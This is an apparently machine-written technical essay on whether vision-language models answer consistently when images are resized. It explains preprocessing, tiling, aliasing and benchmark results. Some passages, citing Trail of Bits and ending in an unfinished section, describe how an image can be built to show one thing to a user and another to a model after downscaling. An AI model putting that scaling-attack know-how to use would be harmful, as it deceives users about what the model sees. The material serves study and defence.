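# Scale consistency as a robustness requirement for vision-language models

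## What happens to an image before a vision-language model reads it?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Claude, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 are commercial examples; Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 have weights that anyone can download. People use these models to answer questions about receipts, charts, photographs and screenshots. Before the network processes an image, software unpacks the file into a grid of pixels, often resamples it (computes a new grid of a different size for the same picture), and cuts the result into small squares.

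The presentation view is the image at the size the user sees, and the model view is the resized image that the model's vision encoder receives. The user may be unable to tell how much the two differ. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how Vertex AI Studio, a Google console for developers, displayed the full-size picture while the model worked from a shrunken one. Research has the same gap. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) points out that human annotators decide the correct answer from the full-resolution image, whereas the model receives only a processed array of numbers.

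### One screenshot, step by step

Suppose a user sends a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel screenshot to a Claude model on Anthropic's standard resolution tier. Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the rules in enough detail to work out by hand what happens to the image.

The software first decodes the JPEG or PNG file into rows of pixels, each holding three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue, and corrects the orientation if necessary. It then resizes the image if it exceeds the model's limits of 1,568 pixels per side and 1,568 visual tokens. A visual token is the vector (a list of numbers) that represents one small patch of the image inside the model. For Claude, a patch measures 28 × 28 pixels. The screenshot would need 69 columns and 39 rows of patches, or 2,691 tokens, so the software shrinks it to 1,456 × 819, the largest size with the same proportions that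 satisfies both limits. It then pads each side with empty pixels up to the next multiple of 28 where needed, which gives 1,456 × 840, or 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens.

Resizing has now removed about 42 percent of the pixels, and menu letters that were 12 pixels tall are about 9. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude 4.7 and later models process the same screenshot at full size, using 2,691 tokens. The standard tier can shrink an image even when both sides are within the edge limit. For example, it reduces an A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels to 924 × 1,307 because the original would use too many tokens.

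The steps after that are easier to follow in an open model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three modules. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector and mixes information between patches through transformer attention. A small two-layer network then compresses each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one visual token. The language model processes these tokens together with the words of the question and writes the answer. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, treat the whole sequence as a causal chain. Evidence can go missing when the software resizes the image, when it cuts the image into patches, or later, when the language model spreads its attention over too many tokens. Later steps cannot restore detail lost in resizing. The language model can guess at that detail, and a correct guess gives the same answer as reading it from the image.

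At one token per 28 × 28 pixels, a square picture 1,344 pixels on a side makes 48 × 48 = 2,304 tokens. The same picture at 672 pixels makes 24 × 24 = 576. Halving the side length cuts the token count to a quarter, and a face that spanned ten tokens across now spans five. The count also changes in jumps. Under Anthropic's rule, a square of 673 pixels needs a 25th row and a 25th column, so one extra pixel per side adds 49 tokens.

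### Fixed size, tiles and native resolution

Designers have settled on three ways of getting an arbitrary picture into a network, and they respond very differently to a change of size.

The oldest approach is to resize every image to the same dimensions. LLaVA-1.5, an early open model, pads each image to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, which always gives 576 tokens (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). Google's Gemma 3 similarly resizes images to 896 × 896 pixels, divides them into a grid of 4,096 patches, and averages these down to 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A fixed token count makes the amount of computation predictable, but the text on a long receipt probably becomes illegible when the image is shrunk to fit a 336-pixel square.

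Resizing every copy of an image to the same fixed size does not entirely remove the problem of scale. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the 1,344-pixel square by a factor of four and the 672-pixel square by a factor of two. The results have the same dimensions but generally different pixel values.

Tiling runs the fixed-size encoder on several pieces of a picture. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang et al., 2026) describes the version used in InternVL, a family of open models. The software picks the grid of at most 12 cells that best matches the picture's proportions, resizes the picture to fill that grid, and cuts it into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels. Each tile yields 256 visual tokens. If there is more than one tile, the software adds a thumbnail of the whole picture as an extra tile, so the maximum is 13 tiles and 3,328 tokens. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) explains that the encoder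 processes each tile separately, so patches in different tiles cannot attend to each other inside the encoder. A word that crosses a tile border is therefore split between tiles and appears whole only in the thumbnail, where it may be too small to read.

Pixel count has little effect on the choice of grid. When Zhao and colleagues raised the longer edge of their test images from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the number of tiles stayed the same for 70.2 percent of questions. Small images are enlarged. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) reports that tiling in that model occasionally enlarged them by large factors to preserve their proportions. For square images, grids of one, four and nine tiles all match the proportions, so InternVL chooses among them by the image's area, producing 256, 1,280 or 2,560 tokens.

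Native-resolution models, such as the Qwen family since Qwen2-VL, use an encoder that accepts a patch grid of any dimensions, so the token count grows with the pixel count. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen's token count grew between 34-fold and 88-fold over the same range of image sizes at which InternVL's grew by a median factor of 1.22. To fit grids of different sizes, Qwen3-VL interpolates the vectors that encode each patch's position.

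*Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) argues that native resolution preserves layout and fine text where tiling may disrupt global structure, but the model's developers had already chosen the native design. The Nemotron team's comparison is more useful because it tested both designs in one model. Native resolution did as well or better on several benchmarks, but a gap remained on the English part of OCRBench-V2, a test of reading text, even after the team resized each image to the dimensions that tiling would have picked. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) still uses tiling, with up to twelve tiles of 384 pixels plus a thumbnail. Schild and de Melo note that Pixtral and the Qwen models, though described as native, also shrink a picture once it exceeds their token budget.

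Commercial providers mostly publish budgets for the number of patches or tokens an image can use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The default setting keeps the image's original dimensions up to 65,535 pixels a side, while the "high" setting shrinks any image above 2,500 patches, so a 2,048-pixel square becomes a 1,600-pixel square. For the older GPT-4o, OpenAI shrinks the image until its shorter side is at most 768 pixels, then charges for each 512-pixel tile. Google's *Media resolution* guide lists a default budget of roughly 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 4, and other settings range from 280 to 2,240.

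The examples below apply some of these rules to the two squares. The Qwen figures use the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), in which each token covers 28 × 28 pixels for Qwen2.5-VL and 32 × 32 for Qwen3-VL.

| Model | 672-pixel square | 1,344-pixel square |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 tokens | 576 tokens |
| Gemma 3 | 256 | 256 |
| GPT-4o, high detail (billed tokens) | 765 | 765 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 | 2,304 |
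| Qwen3-VL | 441 | 1,764 |
| GPT-6 Astra (patches, before the billing multiplier) | 441 | 1,764 |
| Claude, standard tier | 576 | 1,521, after shrinking to 1,092 pixels |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 576 | 2,304 |

*Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) uses the term "visual configuration" for the internal image size, tiling and token grid that the software selects based on a picture's dimensions. Resizing a picture can leave the configuration unchanged or push the picture over a boundary into another one. A user who resizes a window before taking a screenshot can't tell which has happened.

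### How a resizer computes a pixel

The configuration fixes how many pixels the model gets. Their values depend on the resizing method.

*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) breaks ordinary resizing into four phases. The software projects each output pixel to a location in the input, collects the input pixels around that location, weights each by its distance, and adds the weighted values. If the width shrinks to a fraction s of the original, output pixel n lands at input position n/s + ½(1/s − 1). For a halving this is 2n + ½, midway between two input pixels. Resizers usually treat the horizontal and vertical directions separately, so a single row is enough to show how the process works.

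The set of weights is called the kernel. The simplest, nearest neighbour, copies the closest input pixel. A box kernel, or area averaging, gives equal weight to every input pixel that the output pixel covers. Bilinear weights decrease linearly with distance. Bicubic weights follow a smooth cubic curve over 4 × 4 pixels, and some are negative, which keeps edges crisp but can leave a faint halo beside them. Lanczos uses a longer, wavy curve that is closer to the ideal filter in sampling theory. All of these are in use. The settings in *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026) suggest that InternVL2.5's tiles come from bicubic resizing, and *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) shrank its road scenes with Lanczos.

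When a row of four pixels with values 0, 255, 0, 255 (black, white, black, white) is shrunk to half its width, the two output pixels land at positions 0.5 and 2.5, each midway between a black pixel and a white one. Nearest-neighbour sampling must choose between two equally close pixels, and the library's rounding convention determines which it keeps. The result is all black (0, 0) if it keeps the first and third pixels, and all white (255, 255) if it keeps the second and fourth. Box averaging produces a uniform grey (127.5, 127.5) whether the row starts with black or white.

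### Sampling and aliasing

Grey is the correct result, and the sampling theorem explains why. A grid needs more than two samples per repeat to record a repeating pattern without ambiguity. After the halving, there is one sample for every two original pixels, so the new grid can record only patterns that take more than four original pixels to repeat. The black and white row repeats every two, so the new grid can keep only its average brightness, which is grey.

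Aliasing, the false pattern that appears when fine detail is sampled too sparsely, is obvious when the result is solid black, but it can also look plausible. A row 90 pixels wide with a white stripe on every third pixel (0, 0, 255, 0, 0, 255 and so on) has 30 stripes. Keeping every second pixel produces a clean row of 45 pixels that begins 0, 255, 0, 0, 255, 0 and has 15 stripes. A model that counts them perfectly will answer 15, while a person looking at the original will say 30.

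The remedy is anti-aliasing, which removes detail too fine for the new grid before sampling. Averaging in pairs does this crudely. On the striped row it gives 0, 127.5, 127.5, repeating, so the false pattern of 15 is still there at half the contrast, where an ideal filter would leave a flat dark grey of 85. Shocher describes the common practice as stretching the kernel in proportion to the shrinkage, so that it takes in more input pixels, and rescaling the weights to add up to one. Without the stretch, a bilinear kernel that shrinks the width to a quarter draws on only the middle two of every four pixels, so a line one pixel wide in either of the outer positions vanishes.

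A library's "bilinear" resize may or may not stretch the kernel when shrinking an image. Trail of Bits found that the widely used libraries Pillow, PyTorch, OpenCV and TensorFlow differ in their anti-aliasing and in how they align the input and output pixel grids. Attackers use these differences to plant content that appears only when an image is shrunk. Shocher shows that halving an image's width and height twice generally does not give the same result as reducing them to a quarter in one step, although plain box averaging is an exception at those ratios, apart from rounding. A picture that a chat app has shrunk once and the model's software shrinks again can therefore differ from one resized to the same final size in a single step. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the size rule in their guides but not the kernel, so a developer can predict the dimensions of the model view but not its pixels.

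### Same picture, same answer?

Two mathematical terms help describe how a model's output should behave when an image is resampled. Let x be an image, T a resampling of it, and f the model. The model is invariant under T if f(T(x)) = f(x), meaning the output stays the same. It is equivariant if f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is a known change to the output that matches T. Researchers in scale-space theory, which studies families of progressively smoother versions of an image, call equivariance "covariance".

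Whether an answer should change with image size depends on the question. A button's colour should stay the same when the image is resized, but its pixel coordinates should change in proportion. In Anthropic's example, Claude places a table corner at (462, 653.5) on the reduced A4 page, and the matching point on the original scan is (537.5, 760), so a model that gave the same coordinates for both copies would be wrong about at least one.

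Resampling a whole picture also differs from changing an object's size within it. Here, "scale" means only the number of pixels that represent the same scene. A road sign 100 pixels wide in a picture 1,000 pixels wide takes up a tenth of its width. If the picture is shrunk to 500 pixels wide, the sign shrinks to 50 pixels and still takes up a tenth. If the original is instead placed on a blank canvas 2,000 pixels wide, the sign stays 100 pixels wide but takes up only a twentieth. Moving the camera closer changes the sign's share too, and may bring in new detail. Schild and de Melo test both enlargement and padding, and keep the results separate.

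Scale consistency means that a model's answers about differently resampled copies of one image agree as far as the surviving detail allows. Current models do not reliably have it, and *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in most of the systems it tested. What should stay the same in a model's answers when the smaller copies have lost detail? And can the axioms of scale-space theory state that requirement precisely enough to test a real model against it?

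## How often do answers change when an image is resized, and why?

Even a slight reduction in size changes some answers. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shrank pictures to 90 percent of their width and height with a bicubic kernel and asked the same questions again. On NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about photographs, GPT-4o changed 8 percent of its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed 6 percent. Among open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 8 percent, while LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL changed only 2 percent. ("7B" means that the network has about seven billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training.)

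Resizing an image changes answers most often when the question involves reading or counting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 16 percent of its answers on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. On SeedBench, a mixed benchmark, it changed 18 percent of its answers to questions about text and 16 percent for counting, but only 5 percent for visual reasoning.

Rosenfeld and colleagues switched off random sampling, so a model should give the same answer each time it receives the same picture. Variation between runs therefore probably explains few of the changed answers. Shifting a picture sideways by 4 to 16 pixels also changed 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers. The changes are concentrated in questions the model is unsure about. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 88 percent of the questions whose answers stayed the same under the visual changes, compared with 79 percent of all questions.

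### Accuracy at twelve sizes

Res-Bench covers a much wider range of sizes. To build it, Li and colleagues took questions from 13 existing benchmarks, kept those with images more than 1,344 pixels wide and tall, and discarded any question that GPT-4o and InternVL-2.5-72B could both answer without the image. Human reviewers cut the remaining 2,868 questions to 1,200, with 200 for each of six abilities. The team then shrank every image to 12 sizes, with longer edges from 112 to 1,344 pixels in steps of 112, and tested eight models at each size.

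All eight models did better on the largest copies of the images than on the smallest, and most of the improvement came with the first increases in size. GPT-4o answered 42.3 percent of questions correctly at 112 pixels, 54.8 percent at 784 and 56.7 percent at 1,344. Qwen2.5-VL improved more, from 36.2 to 59.9 percent.

The effect of image size depends heavily on the task. Linear fits to the results rise by about 2 points over the full range of sizes for coarse perception and by about 46 points for reading text. When extracting fields such as names and totals from documents, Qwen2.5-VL went from 0.3 to 76.2 percent correct as images got larger. GPT-4o was slightly better at identifying the type of scene in a picture at 112 pixels (83 percent) than at 1,344 (80 percent).

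Much of what Res-Bench records is the ordinary effect of lost detail. Failing to read a receipt 112 pixels tall, for example, doesn't make a model inconsistent. A useful measure has to separate such failures from instability.

### Does ACE measure inconsistency?

Li and colleagues measure instability with the absolute continuous error (ACE), which adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes and ignores their sign. If A₁ to A₁₂ are the accuracies at the 12 sizes, then

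ACE = |A₂ − A₁| + |A₃ − A₂| + … + |A₁₂ − A₁₁|.

The relative continuous error (RCE) divides ACE by the model's average accuracy, which makes strong and weak models easier to compare.

ACE counts improvement as error. MiniCPM-o's accuracy rises from 0.363 to 0.585 as images get larger, without ever falling, and its ACE of 0.222 is exactly that rise. This is the third-worst ACE of the eight models, even though MiniCPM-o simply read more as more detail became available.

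A simple fix is to take the sum of the absolute changes in accuracy between successive sizes and subtract the net rise from the smallest size to the largest. This leaves twice the sum of all the drops, because each drop requires an equal extra rise to reach the same final accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy at 112 px | Accuracy at 1,344 px | ACE | ACE minus net rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.362 | 0.599 | 0.299 | 0.062 |
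| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.420 | 0.538 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.333 | 0.404 | 0.109 | 0.038 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.420 | 0.595 | 0.201 | 0.026 |
| Kimi-VL | 0.369 | 0.573 | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 0.403 | 0.556 | 0.170 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4o | 0.423 | 0.567 | 0.157 | 0.013 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 0.363 | 0.585 | 0.222 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-VL still ranks last. Its value of 0.062 comes from two drops, one of 2.1 points between 1,008 and 1,120 pixels and one of 1.0 point between 1,232 and 1,344. The larger drop is a net loss of 25 questions out of 1,200, and chance may account for part of it.

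The rest of the ranking changes a good deal. mPLUG-Owl3 had the lowest ACE, and reversals make up about a third of that score. Li and colleagues already suspected that its low ACE was an artefact of its narrow range of scores. On 100 questions about the style of an image, its accuracy fell from 39 percent at 112 pixels to 9 percent at 224, then recovered to 36 percent at 1,344. Missing detail can't explain this fall, because the image got larger. After the subtraction, tiling and native-resolution models overlap, although Li and colleagues concluded that tiling models are steadier. The native-resolution Kimi-VL, for example, reverses less than LLaVA-OneVision, which tiles.

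A second weakness of ACE, which subtraction doesn't fix, is that it compares totals, so an answer that turns wrong cancels one that turns right. GPT-4o scored 54.8 percent at both 784 and 896 pixels, which adds nothing to its ACE, even though its accuracy on spatial relations fell from 40.2 to 34.4 percent and its accuracy on object attributes rose from 51.2 to 56.1 percent.

All eight models are old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and OpenAI and Google have each released several generations since. Res-Bench is therefore better evidence of how answers can change with image size than of how often they change in current models.

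### Following each answer

Changes that cancel out in overall accuracy can be found only by following individual questions. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) count harmful flips, where a right answer turns wrong, and helpful flips, where a wrong answer turns right, each as a share of all questions. The harmful rate minus the helpful rate is the drop in accuracy, and their sum is the share of questions whose answers switched between right and wrong.

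In their study of the missing Waldo, published in September 2026, Schild and de Melo tested whether models change their answers when images are enlarged by factors from 1.5 to 6 with bicubic interpolation. An enlarged copy contains everything in the original, so a consistent model should give the same answer, at least until its token budget forces the software to shrink the picture again. Human reviewers who compared the copies side by side noticed occasional mild blur but rarely any change that mattered to the question. The experiment tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 200 from each of five benchmarks.

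Their main measure, the area under the scaling curve (AUSC), starts from the questions that a model answers correctly at the original size. It takes the accuracy on those questions at each of M levels of enlargement and averages between neighbouring levels:

AUSC = 1/(M − 1) × the sum, for j from 1 to M − 1, of ½(Acc_j + Acc_j+1).

A score of 1 means that the model kept all its correct answers. Schild and de Melo computed the same score for pictures centred on a white canvas that was larger along one axis or both. Padding makes every object smaller relative to the frame, so only the enlargement column below tests scale consistency as defined here, but the padding columns help to explain the failures.

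| Model | Accuracy on originals | AUSC, enlargement | AUSC, padding on both axes | AUSC, padding on one axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.604 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.466 | 0.836 | 0.827 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.600 | 0.775 | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.627 | 0.683 | 0.866 | 0.842 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.499 | 0.890 | 0.707 | 0.521 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.499 | 0.777 | 0.719 | 0.569 |
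| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.352 | 0.751 | 0.673 | 0.723 |

Qwen3-VL-8B was the most accurate of the ten models on the original images. It was also the worst at keeping its answers when the images were enlarged, losing about 32 percent of them on average. Schild and de Melo suggest that it may be overfitted to a narrow range of information density, meaning how much of the scene each token covers. The scores get worse from the 2B model to the 8B model, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B does not have this weakness.

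Some of the loss must be noise, and the results for LLaVA-1.5 suggest how much. The model reduces every picture to 336 pixels, so an enlarged copy should reach its encoder almost unchanged, yet it still lost a quarter of its correct answers. Possible reasons include random sampling, lucky answers on the originals, and mistakes by GPT-5-nano, which graded the answers and agreed with human graders on just over 97 percent of 500 cases. Schild and de Melo don't report how often a model changes its answer when given the same picture twice.

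Most of the 32 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B is probably a real effect, unless enlargement makes the noise much worse. With padding on both axes, the same model lost only 13 percent of its correct answers, and that figure includes noise.

Across all enlargements and paddings combined, answers to between 15 percent (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and 26 percent (Llama-3.2-11B) of questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers changed in this way for 18 percent of questions, although its accuracy fell by only about 6 points.

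### How much of this is lucky guessing?

Schild and de Melo's other measure, the prediction variance score (PVS), is the share of a model's wrong answers at the original image size that become correct after a given change to the image. They report values of roughly 0.30 to 0.49 and infer that a substantial fraction of errors comes from how the software turns an image into tokens, and only a small fraction from real limits on reasoning.

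Guessing could produce many of these rescues. A model that has no idea of the answer and guesses afresh for every copy will be right half the time on MME, which asks yes-or-no questions, and a quarter of the time on MMStar, which offers four options. It will almost never be right on MM-Vet and CharXiv, which call for written answers. MathVerse mixes multiple-choice and written questions. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the five benchmarks, guessing alone would give a PVS of (0.5 + 0.25)/5 = 0.15 if every MathVerse question called for a written answer, or 0.20 if every one had four options.

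The published PVS scores are higher than that, but they don't match the paper's own flip rates. By definition, PVS should equal the rate of helpful flips divided by the share of questions the model first got wrong. Schild and de Melo do this division and get 0.159 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.166 for Llama-3.2-11B, but they report PVS values of 0.409 and 0.477. The harmful flip rates agree with AUSC to within a point for every model, so the mismatch seems to lie in PVS.

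The published PVS may count a question as rescued if the model got it right at any of several sizes. This rule isn't in the formula, but it would explain the direction of the gap. It would also make luck matter much more, since four random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68 percent of the time.

The rescue rates calculated for all ten models fall between 0.09 and 0.20, about what guessing would produce. The pattern across benchmarks also suggests guessing, since several models have a high PVS on MME, where a guess is right half the time, even though they keep their correct answers there. This doesn't prove that all the rescues are lucky, because few models are wholly ignorant of every question they get wrong, and a model that keeps its wrong answer can't be guessing afresh. But to conclude from PVS that a model "really knew" the answer, researchers would also need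 to measure how often its answer changes when the image stays the same.

The same caution applies to the results for Llama-3.2-11B. The model answered incorrectly for about half the original images, but it got only 11.4 percent of all questions wrong under every condition. The test used five kinds of alteration, each at several levels, so the model had many chances to answer each question correctly at least once.

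### Three suspected causes

Schild and de Melo attribute the failures to lost detail, the way the encoder handles patches and positions, and attention spread over too many tokens. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

Lost detail is the best-supported explanation. Answers that depend on fine print should go from right to wrong once a picture exceeds the token budget, and stay wrong. Li and colleagues separated detail from token count in a Res-Bench experiment. They padded pictures 224 pixels long with blank pixels to 448, which gave the model as many tokens as a true 448-pixel copy but no extra detail. Accuracy rose only from 0.445 to 0.448. It reached 0.473 when they instead enlarged the small pictures with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail, and 0.532 on the true 448-pixel copies. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the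 two sizes therefore came from what the pictures contained.

Enlarging an image doesn't remove detail if the image stays within the token budget, so the way the image is split into patches is a more likely reason that enlargement hurts. A letter that sat inside one patch may end up across two. Enlargement also spreads each letter over more patches, so each patch holds less of it. If training rarely included text at that magnification, the encoder may represent it badly.

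The position of each patch matters too. Padding an image along one axis adds fewer tokens than padding it along both, but it harmed most models more. Pixtral's AUSC was 0.521 with one axis padded and 0.707 with both, and Llama-3.2 shows a similar gap. Schild and de Melo attribute this to position encodings, which take unusual values in very wide or very tall images. Resizing an image proportionally avoids that problem but still changes the number of positions in a native-resolution model.

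With padding on both axes, all ten models Schild and de Melo tested did worse when the original picture was in the top-left corner of the canvas than when it was in the centre. This is evidence against patch boundaries as the main cause of changed answers, because the corner position keeps the picture aligned with the patch grid, as long as the model doesn't resize the canvas, while centring the picture may break that alignment. Schild and de Melo read this as a learned preference for content in the middle.

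Diluted attention is the least certain of the three explanations. Schild and de Melo's attention maps from Qwen2-VL-2B show attention leaking into blank areas, but they drew the maps for cases where the answer was already wrong, so the maps can't establish how often the leak causes an error. Res-Bench tested padding more directly: 448-pixel pictures scored 0.532 without padding, 0.553 when padded to 896 pixels and 0.525 when padded to 1,344. The final drop fits the theory, but it is less than three points and follows a rise that the theory doesn't predict. Padding along one axis hurts performance despite adding fewer blank tokens, which is also evidence against dilution.

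*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) introduced a test called V²R-Bench. According to Schild and de Melo, the paper instead attributes the failures to errors that build up in the vision encoder and to a poor match between visual and language representations. In that study, "scale" means the size of an object within the frame, so the results apply only partly to resampling.

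### One pixel either side of a boundary

*Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, also from September 2026, includes a control that Schild and de Melo's experiment lacks. It tests whether answers change more when a resize switches the visual configuration.

From each source image the researchers made two pairs of copies. The copies in the crossing pair differ by one pixel in height or width and lie on either side of a boundary, so the software gives them different configurations. The copies in the control pair also differ by one pixel, but both get the same configuration. The model then answers the same question about all of them. A pair counts as a flip if exactly one of its two answers is right. With s = 1 for a right answer and s = 0 for a wrong one, the flip rate over N pairs is the average of |s₁ − s₂|, and the result is a difference:

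Δ = flip rate of crossing pairs − flip rate of control pairs.

A model that guesses, or one that reacts to any small change in the pixels, will change its answers in both kinds of pair. The subtraction removes most of both effects.

Across seven models and four benchmarks, crossing a boundary raised the flip rate by 5.59 percentage points on average. The excess was largest for questions about documents (7.32 points) and smallest for VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs (3.84 points). Of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 showed an excess and one showed no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero for 19 of the 28.

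InternVL3-8B's excess of 10.47 points is unusually large, but it is weak evidence. The InternVL samples had only 22 to 95 questions per benchmark, compared with 256 or 512 for the other models, and all four of InternVL3-8B's intervals included zero. Without the two InternVL models, the average excess is about 4.9 points.

How often a resize crosses such a boundary depends on the model's design. In Qwen3-VL, any resize that changes a side by more than one token's width (32 pixels) changes the grid, whereas many resizes leave InternVL's tiling unchanged.

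### Pixels or configuration?

The two images in a crossing pair differ very slightly in their pixels, and the software also runs them under different configurations. The researchers overrode the software's choice and ran both images of each pair under both configurations, so they could vary either the image or the configuration while holding the other fixed.

The test covered one model from each of four families: Qwen3-VL-8B, MiniCPM-V-4.5, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL3-8B. In all four, changing the configuration flipped more answers than changing the image, by 3.56 to 7.93 points. Giving both copies the same configuration reduced disagreement, but used more tokens or lowered accuracy.

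This is good evidence that the configuration itself matters. It is weaker evidence that configuration matters more than pixels, because the images in a pair differed by only one row or column, and a resize from 2,000 pixels to 500 changes the pixels far more.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the token grid. The configuration includes the internal image size, so switching it also makes the software resample the picture to different dimensions before encoding. Some of the answer changes may therefore come from the resampling kernel and any aliasing it leaves, even though the input file stayed the same.

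### Text that a model can read but doesn't use

To study what goes wrong, the researchers collected 300 errors that disappeared when the same image was processed under the other configuration. For each error, they kept the visual tokens that had produced the wrong answer and changed only the wording of the prompt. They asked the model to transcribe the relevant part of the image, describing the field or hinting at its location where needed, but never giving the answer. The researchers call this guided reading and count it as a success only if the transcription is complete, including any signs and units.

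In 178 of the 300 cases (59.3 percent), the model could read the text it had just failed to use in its answer. For example, a one-pixel difference in image height cut the number of tiles from four to two for MiniCPM-V-4.5, and its answer changed from "24" to "1". But when asked to read the text below the name "LOPEZ", it answered "24" from the same two tiles.

In these cases the necessary detail had survived the resize and reached the language model, so the errors violate scale consistency. The other 122 are harder to classify, because the detail may have been lost or a better prompt might have recovered it. "Readable" also means readable with a hint about where to look, which makes the task easier than the original question.

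The researchers used attention knockout to see what had changed inside a model. This method blocks the words of the prompt and answer from attending to chosen visual tokens. They used LLaVA-NeXT because its visual tokens map neatly onto regions of the image. In each case, they measured the effect of blocking the tokens that covered the relevant text, then subtracted the effect of blocking an equal number of tokens from elsewhere in the same view.

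| Configuration | Original answer changes | Guided reading fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the right answer | 82.1% | 71.8% |
| Gave the wrong answer | 38.5% | 74.4% |

The model's answers usually depended on the relevant region when they were correct, but depended on it much less when they were wrong. With guided reading, answers depended on the region about equally under both configurations.

The researchers repeated the comparison with probabilities. For each condition they measured d, how far blocking the target lowered the average log-probability of the model's own output, beyond the effect of blocking other tokens. They then computed

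J = (d for right answers − d for wrong answers) − (d for reading under the right configuration − d for reading under the wrong one).

For the key words of the output, J was 1.596 in natural logarithms (95 percent interval 0.843 to 2.411), or roughly a fivefold difference in probability per token. Over the full output, J was 0.451, and its interval also excluded zero.

These results describe the errors well, but they explain less than they seem to. A wrong answer is unlikely to come from the text that contains the right one, so we would almost expect it to depend less on that text. It is still unclear why a different grid or tiling makes the model rely less on that text. The test also covers only one fairly old model.

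Prompting can recover many of the lost answers. Asking the model to check its answer fixed 18.5 percent of the 178 readable cases. Pointing it to the right field raised the total to 36.5 percent, and having it transcribe or describe the picture before answering raised it to 82.6 percent. A user who doesn't already know the answer would do worse than the headline figure of 97.2 percent, because the researchers reached it by using the known correct values to choose among the model's transcriptions. They also counted a case as fixed if any of the methods worked, so repeated attempts again raise the figure.

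### Larger numbers and newer models

VLM-RobustBench reports far larger losses, but under severe shrinking. Saxena and colleagues tested 49 kinds of alteration on two benchmarks. One alteration shrank images to 15 percent of their width and height, leaving about 2 percent of the pixels. On MMBench, a general test of visual questions, this lowered average accuracy by 4.9 points for the Qwen3-VL models, 6.7 for Molmo2, 8.8 for Gemma 3 and 9.7 for InternVL3.5. These losses are surprisingly small given how much detail the shrinking destroys.

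The figures for enlargement look much worse. The "upsample" alteration, at a factor of 6, lowered scores by 26 to 34 points depending on the model, and turned 29 to 36 percent of all answers from right to wrong. Saxena and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are "spatially fragile" and suspect that interpolation disturbs the patterns the encoder normally receives within each patch.

Gemma 3's result makes this hard to accept. Like LLaVA-1.5, Gemma 3 resizes every picture to a fixed size, so a plain sixfold enlargement should reach its encoder looking almost the same as the original. But it lost 32 points, probably because the test crops the enlarged picture back to its original size, which would leave only 1/36 of the scene. Saxena and colleagues don't say whether the test crops pictures. If it does, the models failed because most of the picture was missing, and the result isn't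 evidence about resizing. The conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* extends the test to 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and still reports a largest drop of 34 points.

These experiments include few of the models that people use in December 2026. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) appeared in November but tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-11B and GPT-4.1. All three lost accuracy as images shrank, though GPT-4.1 lost very little. The paper suggests that GPT-4.1's training data included a wide range of image sizes, which is plausible but speculative.

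One result suggests that the problem persists in a newer model. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 on locating symbols in drawings. In its high-resolution mode, the model often reported about the right number of symbols but put them in the wrong places. No rescaling or shift of its coordinates, even one fitted to the known answers, recovered the correct positions. If the model had merely given coordinates for a resized copy of the image, rescaling would have corrected them.

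## Can an image say one thing at full size and another when shrunk?

The failures described so far happened with ordinary pictures. People can also deliberately build an image that shows one thing at full size and another after software shrinks it. They can do this in two ways, which require different remedies.

In an aliasing image, the resizing method skips most of the pixels or gives them very little weight, so a small minority determines what the reduced copy shows. The new content is a false pattern, like the 15 stripes that appeared when a resizer kept every second pixel, but this one is deliberate. A masked image contains the second picture at every size, as broad patches of light and dark, but fine detail hides it until shrinking removes that detail. Averaging over all the pixels suppresses the hidden content of an aliasing image and brings out that of a masked one, so changing the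 resizing kernel is a reasonable way to tell them apart.

### A sheep that shrinks to a wolf

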